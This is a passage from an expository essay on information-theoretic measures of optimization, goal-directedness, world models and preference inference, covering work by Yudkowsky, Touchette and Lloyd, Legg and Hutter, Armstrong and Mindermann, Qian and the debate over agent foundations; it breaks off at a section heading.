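For example, let the outcomes A, B, C and D have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 1. Then Z is 8 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 16, and M gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These are the probabilities of Shannon's four-letter source, so his codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits fit them exactly. An action that leads to A or B with equal probability has an expected utility of 2.5 and an average length of 1.5 digits. For an action that leads to A or C with equal probability, both figures are 2.

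The first action seems to be better by half a bit, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that this number means very little. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory, multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any of the person's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. If all the utilities double, the difference between the actions grows from half a bit to one bit, although the agent behaves exactly as before. Changing the base of the logarithm in Shannon's theory multiplies every source's entropy by the same factor, but each agent's utilities can have a different unit, so the bits can't show which of two agents optimizes more.

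The pair tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome and asking what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This removes the problem of units but creates another. Suppose that three outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 3 are equally likely. Achieving the best one scores 0.42 bits. If somebody adds to the list a disaster with a utility of −1,000 that has no chance of happening, the score becomes 1.58 bits. (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that such additions could make the score as low as one likes. In fact they push it towards Yudkowsky's original measure, which here is log2 3.)

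### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

Three months later, in August 2023, they copied Shannon's axiomatic method. They wrote down what a measure of optimization should be like and looked for formulas that fitted:

1. It changes continuously with the probabilities and the utilities.
2. It stays the same if every utility is multiplied by the same positive number.
3. It stays the same if every utility rises by the same amount.
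4. It is zero for an action that leaves expected utility at the baseline level.
5. It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
6. The score of an action is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, just as entropy is the average of log2(1/p).

They added an informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not just expected utility again, and this requirement causes the conflict. Requirement 6 makes the measure an average over outcomes, and requirement 5 makes it rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that any two such averages differ only in their zero point and unit. Requirement 4 fixes the zero point, so only the unit is left to choose. For instance, one could express the gain in expected utility as a fraction of the gap in utility between the worst outcome and the best.

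The six formal requirements are consistent, excluding agents who are indifferent to everything. But they yield the quantity the pair started from, whereas Shannon's three requirements yielded a new one. The pair called the result only moderately strong evidence against finding such a measure, because a unit that depends in some clever way on the baseline and the utilities might still be interesting.

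Yudkowsky's measure satisfies requirement 6 but breaks requirements 4 and 5. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely at baseline. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best or worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2 but averages 0.79 bits. Even doing nothing averages 0.72 bits.

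Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up requirement 6. He would first measure how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of what anyone wants. The action would then get credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility, and any further disturbance would count as wasted. One can measure disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra digits needed to describe outcomes drawn from the baseline in a code designed for the new probabilities.

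If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely at baseline, an action that raises the chance of the good one to 0.89 scores 0.68 bits, and an action that makes it certain scores infinitely many. The score could equally be the number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes from the new probabilities in a code designed for the baseline, which would give 0.5 bits and 1 bit. Both versions score certainty higher, but the difference is infinite in the first and 0.5 bits in the second.

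### What happens over many trials

A theorem that Harald Cramér proved in 1938 favours the second version. Shannon's formulas became exact only for long messages, so it makes sense to look at long series of outcomes too. Suppose an agent faces the same kind of situation n times, the baseline outcomes are independent, and only the total utility matters. One can then apply Yudkowsky's measure to the whole series by asking how likely the baseline was to produce a total at least as high as the agent's. Cramér's theorem implies that, as n grows, the number of bits per trial approaches the smallest divergence from the baseline that gives the required average utility, with the code based on the baseline.

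In the example, the agent gets the good outcome 890 times in 1,000. The chance of doing at least as well by tossing a fair coin is about 2^(−500), so the agent has achieved about half a bit of optimization per trial. The proof bounds that chance above and below, and the two bounds agree in the exponent. The result doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes or the exact total, and doubling the utilities doesn't change it.

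This is as close as a measure of optimization comes to having a coding theorem, but it still falls some way short. The theorem gives the time random search would take to match the agent, not what the agent itself needs. A person who can see the coins and turn them over could easily get 1,000 heads. The theorem also still takes the baseline as an input. And because it is about averages over independent trials, it is of little use when one decision matters far more than all the others, which is the case that worries people who fear a powerful AI.

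### What a controller can do with half a bit

A theorem from physics concerns what an agent needs. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) asked how much a controller's knowledge can help it reduce the uncertainty about a system. They gave a fuller treatment in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). A blind controller, such as a handbrake, acts the same way whatever the system is doing, while a feedback controller, such as a thermostat, acts on a sensor reading.

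Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the reading. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the most entropy that a blind controller with the same actions could remove, from any starting distribution. Feedback can therefore add at most as many bits as the sensor conveys.

Suppose the system is a fair bit, the sensor misreads it with probability 0.11, and the controller can either leave the bit alone or flip it. Neither action reduces the entropy of a bit, whether fair or biased, so a blind controller cannot reduce it either, and B is zero. With feedback, the controller flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1. The bit then ends up as 0 unless the sensor was wrong, so it is 0 with probability 0.89, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.5. The sensor is equivalent to the channel that flips 11 per cent of its digits, which conveys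 0.5 bits about a fair input, so the controller meets the bound exactly.

The proof in the 2004 paper is short:

1. Once the reading is fixed, the controller's action is fixed too, so it is in the position of a blind controller that starts from whatever uncertainty the reading leaves. It can remove at most B bits of that.
2. Averaged over all the readings, at least H(X|C) − B bits of uncertainty about the final state therefore remain for somebody who knows the reading.
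3. Somebody who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain, so H(X′) is at least H(X|C) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem.

The same limit applies to continuous quantities. Let a position vary around its target with power P, and let the sensor add random noise of power N. If P and N are equal, a controller that corrects by the full reading removes nothing, because it replaces the original error with an equally large one from the sensor. Touchette and Lloyd found that a controller that corrects by only P/(P + N) of the reading removes ½ log2(1 + P/N) bits, which is all the information the sensor conveys. Several engineers published this formula for channel capacity in 1948.

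Some systems are so unstable that every available action increases their entropy, which makes B negative. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a simple equation that makes a number jump chaotically, and a controller that holds the number near 0.7356 through small adjustments. Near that value, errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 at each step, so the controller needs at least 0.59 bits of new information per step to keep the error from growing. In the simulations, a controller whose sensor rounded off the position came close to this limit, while one whose sensor added random noise did clearly worse.

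This bound covers every controller with the given actions, just as Shannon's converse covered every code. Engineers have other limits that are as broad. Hendrik Bode, in whose group Shannon worked during the war, showed that linear feedback which suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains that the information-theoretic versions of such limits apply to any stabilizing controller that can't see the future, including one that learned its behaviour from data.

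### When the controller falls short of the bound

The bound holds for every system, but in many cases no controller can reach it. Suppose the bit is already 0 with probability 0.89, so its entropy is half a bit. The same sensor now conveys about 0.21 bits, but no rule for flipping the bit reduces its entropy. When the sensor reads 1, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so flipping it makes no difference. When the sensor reads 0, the bit is almost certainly 0 already.

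The gap closes if the controller can take a large number n of these bits together and rearrange their joint states in any reversible way. By Shannon's argument about typical sequences, about 2^(0.29n) states remain likely after the readings. Different readings leave different sets of likely states, but the sets are about the same size, so the controller can move each of them onto one common set. This lowers the entropy from 0.5 to about 0.29 bits per bit, so the controller has removed all 0.21. The details average out, as they do in Shannon's theorems, but most real controllers can't rearrange their surroundings so freely.

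The theorem is also weaker than it seems, because B covers every possible starting distribution. For example, a panel might have two buttons and ten switches, with each switch on or off at random. One button, chosen by a coin toss, turns all the switches off, and the other does nothing. Somebody who presses a button blindly removes five bits of entropy on average. Somebody who knows which button works removes ten, so one bit of knowledge removes five more bits of entropy. The theorem still holds, because a blind controller would remove ten bits if the left-hand button were certain to work, which makes the limit eleven. In a situation like this, the theorem gives little indication of how much the information helps.

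In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth looks for another way that details might drop out. He compares the world to the party game in which people whisper a message along a line. Information about the original can only decrease at each step, so whatever survives a long series of steps must pass through the later ones almost perfectly. Suppose somebody cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, then does the same with each new piece, and so on, with a typical error of one millimetre per cut. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces. Each is typically about three millimetres off the original length, but their average is only about one millimetre off, and further rounds hardly change it.

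An agent's influence on distant events also passes through many steps, so it should survive mainly in summaries like this average. That would make long-range optimization simpler to describe. But one commenter found the mathematics close to a tautology, because it proves that a shrinking quantity eventually stops shrinking. The commenter also didn't know how to find the surviving summaries in general. The theorem doesn't supply a measure of optimization either.

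### Low entropy and good outcomes

A controller that sets a fair bit to 1 removes exactly as much entropy as one that sets it to 0, even if 0 means a patient lives and 1 means the patient dies. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, but not all of it. In their later paper, they add that some applications call for a different criterion, or for raising entropy, as in mixing.

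In an example from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, a goal determines which entropy matters. A single switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and the laws of thermodynamics require that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Total entropy has not fallen, but the photon's state does not affect whether the world survives.

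Replacing entropy with expected utility in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem would put the goal back, but it removes the term for the sensor's information. The argument then shows only that feedback can't raise expected utility by more than the best blind action could from the most favourable starting point. If the bit is worth 1 when it ends as 0 and nothing otherwise, that limit is 1, regardless of how good the sensor is.

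The inequality that limited what an adversary could learn from Wentworth's leaking radio does better. Applied to control, it implies that feedback can raise expected utility above that of the best blind action by at most 0.59 × √I(X;C) times the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. For the fair bit and the sensor that errs 11 per cent of the time, the limit is 0.42, and the controller gains 0.39 by raising the chance of a 0 from 0.5 to 0.89. The bound applies to every utility function, including one that ranks 1 above 0.

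## Whether agency and values can be inferred from what a system does

An observer can't learn which utility function a particular system has from a limit that holds for every utility function. Shannon's quantities are easier to estimate. Someone who doesn't know the probabilities of the four-letter source can estimate its entropy by counting the letters in a long sample. Someone who counts a different long sample will get nearly the same answer, and both estimates will usually improve with more counting. If agency and values resemble information, an observer should be able to estimate them similarly by watching what a system does.

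### A universal measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to people, flies and computer programs alike. IQ would not do, because it only compares a person with other people. They also couldn't assume that a machine understands instructions, so they borrowed a method from research on animals, in which experimenters guide a rat towards a problem by rewarding it. Their measure adds up the rewards an agent would collect in every computable environment:

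Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule for what it does after any history, and ν is an environment. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments have a smaller K and count for more. No computer can calculate the sum exactly, and Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

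A program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, one in which a left-hand lever gives a reward of 1 and one in which a right-hand lever does. In one language, the programs for them are one bit and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. In another language, the lengths are swapped. An agent that always pulls the left-hand lever scores 1/2 in the first language and 1/8 in the second. The scores are reversed for an agent that always pulls the right-hand lever, so which agent is more intelligent depends on the language.

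Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the full measure has the same fault in an extreme form. Here the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs, corresponds to the language. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, one can choose a machine that brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. One can also choose a machine on which AIXI, the agent designed to get the highest score, scores almost nothing while other agents score almost the maximum.

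Their main construction produces the kind of agent that Wyeth warned about, one that never tries an unfamiliar action because it might be disastrous. It uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. Suppose an agent gives this environment ten times as much weight as all the others together. Breaking the rule can then be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so an agent that expects more than 0.1 from following the rule will keep following it.

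Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, which might be a reason not to choose them, but they don't know what a natural machine is. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but he proved that the average he needed doesn't exist. Requiring a machine that some reference machine can simulate with a short program still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

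Even with an agreed machine, the measure would show only how well an agent pursues rewards that somebody else has set, not whether the agent has a goal of its own.

### How goal-directed is a mouse?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor, sees cheese at the left or right end with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. They calculate its "maximum entropy goal-directedness" as follows:

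1. Choose a possible utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a range of imaginary mice, all with the same goal but with different levels of skill.
3. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, and measure how much better it predicts than the assumption that the mouse moves at random.

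The best match is an imaginary mouse that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Recording each move takes one bit if we assume the mouse moves at random, but an average of 0.72 bits if we use this model, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores one bit. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.) The same calculation gives the capacity of a channel that flips binary digits at random. A mouse that goes the wrong way 11 per cent of the time scores half a bit, which is the capacity per digit of a channel that flips 11 per cent of its digits.

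Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, so it avoids the problem with units that affects bits of expected utility. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If the observer doesn't know the goal, a computer can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's, so an observer can look for evidence without waiting a week.

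One test of the measure used a small simulated world, a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As a good policy was made to act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. Making the target larger also lowered the score for the true goal, since reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target and so looked like an agent that wanted only that part, which was not the goal the experimenters had set.

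A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit on the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues point out that neither mouse's behaviour is likely to be an accident, and that one can give the second mouse's score a minus sign. The score itself measures how strongly a utility function shapes behaviour, but not whether the system wants more utility or less.

The score also depends on which variables the observer considers. Any system that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does, so the observer has to exclude the system's own actions from the possible goals. If the mouse is looking for water and the observer hasn't recorded where the water is, its score will be too low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes several conceptual and technical problems with the definition, concludes that nobody can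 measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how it emerges in simulations instead.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a similar argument about agency as a whole. They take a standard list of four conditions for agency and argue that an observer can judge whether a system meets each one only after making a choice that the system doesn't determine.

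- An agent has a boundary. But if a man is feeling his way with a stick, the stick could count as part of him or as part of his surroundings.
- An agent is the source of its actions. A causal model can be used to test this, but whether the test finds an agent depends on which variables the model includes.
- An agent has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all.
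- An agent adapts. A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs adapts if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work. It is most convincing about goals, where the choice can change the answer completely. It is less troubling about boundaries, because people can describe the man with or without the stick and still understand each other.

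A theory can be exact even if what it measures depends on a frame. A passenger's speed is different when measured from the train than from the platform, but physicists have a rule for converting one speed into the other. Nobody has such a rule for judgements about agency, and Abel and colleagues have not yet defined a frame precisely.

Scientists choose how to describe a system based on what they want to predict. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes a slime mould that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist sees feedback loops, a developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour, and a cognitive scientist may see no agent at all, because the mould has no working memory or representation of a goal. They also expect different results from new experiments. Hallgren thinks each description works for some purposes, which would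 make agency a useful way of modelling a system rather than a property that could be measured once and for all.

### World models from behaviour

Researchers have had more success with another part of agency, the agent's model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an observer can work out how an agent's world behaves from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent. (Jonathan Richens and David Abel also helped to write the paper on frames.)

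Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with a probability the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the agent that it must press a red or green button and then pull the lever 100 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most k times, and if it presses green, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than k times. If the probability is 0.3, a good agent will press green when k is 10 and red when k is 50. By trying different values of k, the observer finds that the agent switches at around 30, and so learns that the probability is about 0.3 without ever seeing the hatch.

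The theorem puts a limit on the error in such an estimate. If the true probability is p, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the greatest number of sub-goals in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its chance of success may fall short of the best possible. For p = 0.3, a perfect agent and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one, if it can handle goals with 1,001 sub-goals. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a good deal about its world if it does nearly this well on very long tasks.

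Richens and colleagues assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see the whole world and reach any state from any other, and that the agent never chooses at random. They also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the world or choose at random, provided they do more than half as well as the best possible agent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a way to check which parts of the world model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour, so the agent need not be good at everything.

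An agent with only one goal reveals less about its world than one with more goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates exactly how much a single-goal agent reveals. If a world has n states and the agent can take m actions in each, the best policy carries n log2 m bits of information about the world. With three states and two actions, there are eight possible policies, so learning which one is best gives the observer three bits.

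The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another policy is best. So if the observer initially considers all worlds equally likely, each of the eight policies is best in an eighth of them. The result is the same for every reward except one that is equal in all states. It extends the work of Touchette and Lloyd from a single act of control to long sequences of actions.

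All these theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. Suppose that one of two actions is more likely to lead to food, and the observer doesn't know which. If the observer knows that the agent wants food, the agent's choice gives one bit of information about which action that is. But if the agent is just as likely to be avoiding food, its choice gives no information about this. The choice depends on both the agent's goal and its world, so the observer can't infer either from the choice alone. Similarly, an observer can infer the device's key only by measuring both its radio signal and its power consumption.

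Somebody who knows either an agent's goal or its model of the world can use its behaviour to learn about the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the subject for mathematicians, points out that behaviour alone always fits many pairs of goal and model. It adds that the theorems don't show how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

### Is entropy any better off?

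Entropy also depends on the choice of probability model. If a source emits ABABAB endlessly, an observer who counts single letters finds equal numbers of As and Bs and estimates one bit per letter. An observer who notices that the letters alternate estimates zero bits per letter. Both calculate correctly, but they use different models.

However, anyone can compare two models by the lengths of the codes they produce. The first observer's code uses a digit for every letter, while the second's uses almost no digits, so the second model is better. Even for English, whose entropy still has no settled value, a better model produces a shorter code. Some of the dependence also disappears in mutual information, which determines a channel's capacity. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres adds about 6.6 bits (log2 100) to its entropy, but as Harwood and colleagues note, mutual information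 doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

The dependence is no worse than this for an agent's world model if the observer knows the agent's goal. It is clearly worse for Legg and Hutter's measure, because no experiment shows that one reference machine is better than another. Goal-directedness is in between. An observer can compare possible goals by how well they predict behaviour, but can't tell this way whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it.

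### Preferences and mistakes

One might find out what people want by offering them choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem gives this method a mathematical basis. It assumes that a person can compare any two gambles and that their preferences are never circular. It also assumes that mixing both gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is preferred, and that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. A person who meets these conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit.

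For example, suppose having nothing is worth 0 and having a car is worth 1. The experimenter offers a person a choice between a bicycle and a lottery ticket for the car, and varies the chance of winning. If the person switches to the ticket when that chance reaches 20 per cent, the bicycle is worth 0.2.

Real people often break the conditions, and Richens and colleagues note that current AI agents do too. A more basic difficulty is that the method treats every choice as a sign of what the person wants. Someone who misunderstands lotteries might switch at 20 per cent even though they value the bicycle far more than that.

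Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how serious this is in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split the explanation of behaviour into two parts, a reward function, which represents what somebody wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The observer sees only the actions. If Alice always chooses tea over coffee, at least three explanations fit:

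| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What she drinks |
|---|---|---|
| R: tea is worth 1, coffee 0 | Takes the best option | Tea |
| −R: tea is worth −1, coffee 0 | Takes the worst option, believing it to be the best | Tea |
| Nothing: both are worth 0 | Takes tea out of habit | Tea |

The second explanation is absurd, but no choice of drink can refute it, because it always makes the same prediction as the first. If Alice chooses tea 80 per cent of the time, she may like tea and make a mistake one time in five, or like coffee and make a mistake four times in five. Observing more choices would measure the 80 per cent more precisely, but wouldn't show which drink she likes.

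Engineers face a similar problem with a channel that flips 89 per cent of its digits. It conveys as much information as one that flips 11 per cent, if the receiver knows to reverse every digit. The receiver can tell which channel it is if the sender transmits a test message that the receiver already knows. The equivalent for Alice would be a choice where the observer already knew what she wanted.

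### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. But if simplicity is measured by program length, the absurd explanation of Alice's behaviour is hardly more complex than the sensible one, because it only adds one minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner. A slightly different programming language could make the absurd explanation shorter. More data would not make up for the choice of language here, although it does in Solomonoff induction.

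The explanation from habit is even harder to rule out. Any complete account of what Alice wants and how she chooses can also be used to calculate what she will do. So the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour can't be much longer than the shortest such account, and it may well be shorter. Adding "and she wants nothing" to that program takes only a few bits. An explanation that refers to her wishes therefore can't be much simpler than one that denies she has any.

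The true explanation is probably much longer. Suppose a chess player wants to win but tends to overlook attacks by knights. This account implies what the player would have done without the weakness, which the record of the games does not show. Somebody trying to help the player needs that extra information, but a preference for short programs counts against including it.

### How modest are the assumptions?

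People often infer what others want, and they are usually roughly right. A shopkeeper who sees Alice buy tea every week assumes that she means to buy tea and not coffee. This suggests that a few modest assumptions about people may be enough to infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute this, but they argue that the assumptions can't themselves come from observation.

The most common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In the version that economists and computer scientists often use, each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of choosing an option by a fixed factor. If that factor is two, Alice's odds of four to one mean that tea is worth two units more to her than coffee. This assumption rules out both the absurd explanation and the idea that she wants nothing.

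The assumption that people usually act on their values causes trouble when they make the same mistake regularly. A smoker who wants to give up may still light a cigarette on most occasions, and by this assumption must value smoking. One could also assume that people's considered statements count for more than their habits. That seems right for smoking, but less obviously right for someone who says they love opera and never goes. Each such assumption is partly a judgement about which of a person's impulses are really theirs, and reasonable people disagree about that.

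Modest assumptions are probably good enough for recommending a drink. They would have to be much more accurate to guide a powerful AI, because of Goodhart's law. They also don't carry over to the opposite problem of inferring what an AI wants, because an observer has much less reason to assume that an AI's mistakes resemble a person's. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a neural network might eventually reveal its goals more reliably than watching its behaviour, but the science of doing this is still young.

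### Qian's theory of value

Qian avoids the problem of inference by starting with the goal. In "A Mathematical Theory of Value", an agent divides a limited resource, such as time or money, among several activities. The amount that goes to each is e, and a weight k says how much that activity contributes to the goal. Qian assumes that extra resources bring diminishing returns and that the values of separate activities add up. The crucial axiom is scale invariance: multiplying every amount by the same factor changes the total value by a constant, however the agent has divided the resource. The result is

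V = Σ k ln e.

Suppose somebody has eight hours for two tasks with weights 3 and 1, and a plan's score is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the hours spent on each task. The best plan divides the hours in proportion to the weights, six and two, and scores 3 ln 6 + ln 2, or about 6.07. Spending four hours on each scores 5.55. If the total is sixteen hours, divided in the same proportions, both scores rise by 2.77, so the advantage of the better plan stays the same.

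The formula is only as convincing as the axiom. Qian acknowledges that an additive version of the axiom would give a straight line instead of a logarithm, and the best plan would then be to spend all eight hours on the first task. The theory also does not cover goals with a threshold, such as getting enough fuel to reach an island, where half the fuel is not worth almost as much as all of it.

A second part of the theory comes closer to Shannon's matching bounds. Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin at even odds and gets a tip that is right 89 per cent of the time. The gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if 89 per cent of it goes on the side the tip favours and 11 per cent on the other. It then grows by an average factor of 2^0.5 per bet, doubling about every two bets. The exponent, 0.5, is the mutual information between the tip and the coin, measured in bits. A gambler who bets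 as if the same tip were 99.9 per cent reliable slowly goes broke.

This is a real theorem with a definite task, but John Kelly proved it for gambling in 1956, as Qian acknowledges. It also gives the value of information only for an agent whose resources multiply from one round to the next. Earlier versions of the paper also stated as a theorem that the growth rates of several agents could not add up to more than the entropy of the world they share. That claim was at least exact enough to check, as Shannon's theorems are, and a reviewer found a counterexample: two agents who both know everything can each grow at the full rate.

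Qian tested the second part on ten small language models and three sets of questions with known answers. The mutual information between a model's answers and the correct ones rose with the model's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It also closely predicted how fast a hypothetical gambler who relied on the model would gain wealth on new questions. The correlation with accuracy is to be expected, since more accurate models should share more information with the correct answers. Because the benchmarks supplied those answers, the experiment tested the models' knowledge rather than their values. Another part of the theory, an equation for how goals drift in a population of agents, requires the agents' goals to remain different. In every population Qian tried, the goals converged, and the paper now presents the equation only as mathematics.

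The weights k have to come from outside the theory. Qian writes that beliefs can adjust to the facts and prices to supply and demand, but that goals "have no target the world supplies", and credits Armstrong and Mindermann with the point that nobody can infer goals from behaviour. An observer could use the formula to infer the weights from how somebody divides their time, but only by assuming that the person divides it well. Under that assumption, six hours on one task and two on another would imply weights of 3 and 1. But somebody who cares equally about both tasks and misjudges how long they take might divide their time in the same way.

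## Whether a theory of agency needs experiments and a working technology

If observing a system can't settle what it wants, more observation may not help anyone define wanting either. Altair takes a similar view of the whole field in his August 2025 post *Agent foundations*. People sometimes ask him what experiments he plans to do, which he compares to asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed to do an experiment next.

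### Altair's case against experiments

Agency, like computation, doesn't seem to depend on what a system is made of. Engineers can build an adding machine from gears or transistors, and the same theory describes what it can compute, so a theorist need not examine either. Chemists do have to examine their materials, because everyday experience fits countless theories of matter. But Altair thinks decades of living among people, who are agents, have given researchers all the facts about agents they need. They don't understand those facts, much as a mathematician may know the axioms without knowing whether a conjecture follows from them.

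Altair adds that AI reverses the usual order of science. Physicists observe events and look for the laws behind them, whereas AI developers already know the laws, because they wrote the learning algorithm, and want to know what will happen. They may want to know, for example, how many powerful systems would try to gain resources whatever their final goals. Nobody could find out by experiment in 2025, because systems that powerful didn't exist, and building one to see what it did might have killed everyone.

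Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation. He doubts that Archimedes could have invented it, since nothing in Archimedes' life would have suggested a computing machine. But he thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have invented it, without knowing anything about transistors, if they had believed the world depended on it. Much of the theory of quantum computing likewise came before any quantum computer. Altair also cites the nuclear physicists who got their first reactions and explosions mostly right at the first attempt. That example helps him less, because those physicists had spent years measuring how atomic nuclei absorb neutrons.

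### Turing's question and string theory

An anonymous critic in the discussion of *Agent foundations* replied that researchers do have agents to test, namely people and AI models, and that anybody can run cheap experiments on the models. If a theory of agency predicts nothing about either, there is little reason to trust its predictions about the first dangerous systems, which may be just as untidy. The critic added that people behave like ideal agents in some ways and not in others, and the same is presumably true of AI models. Researchers don't yet know which ways those are, and they would have to study people and models to find out.

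A correct theorem may not matter in practice. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data. An algorithm that takes 10^30 steps for each item of data meets this definition, but at a billion steps a second it would need far longer than the age of the universe to process one item.

Altair wrote that Turing developed the theory of computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters corrected him. Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in logic posed by David Hilbert. Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given axioms. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version.

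The mistake weakens his analogy less than one might expect. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations, and Turing based his imaginary machine on what such a person does with pencil and paper, so familiar experience did give him enough data. But he also had a definite question from Hilbert, and to prove that no mechanical procedure would work, he first had to define "mechanical procedure". Researchers in agent foundations have experience of agents, but nobody has given them a similarly definite question.

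Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, which describes particles at energies that no accelerator can reach. On this view, researchers in agent foundations reason about ideal minds that nobody can build, then adjust their models to fit the people and AI systems they already know. Early computer scientists, by contrast, could expect computers to be built. Altair called this a misconception. He wants to understand agency in general, and his theory is supposed to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked for examples of these predictions.

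Altair then clarified that he meant "experiments" more narrowly than any contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he will look for concrete ways to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he had no such theory, so he had nothing to check, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when to start testing. Small tests can be useful long before a theory is complete. When MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure of goal-directedness on a simulated agent, the best-fitting goal was not the one they had set. Perhaps they could have worked this out without the simulation, but the simulation made it hard to miss.

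Observation can also suggest what to prove. Mateusz Bagiński, who was sympathetic to Altair, thought that agency might resemble computation but might equally resemble the complex systems that biologists study. His example was Kleiber's law, under which the energy an animal uses is proportional to its mass raised to the power 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Max Kleiber found the pattern by measuring animals in the 1930s, and Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it in the 1990s from the way blood vessels branch. Probably no one would have set out to derive the number 3/4 without first seeing it in the data.

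### What Shannon could try out

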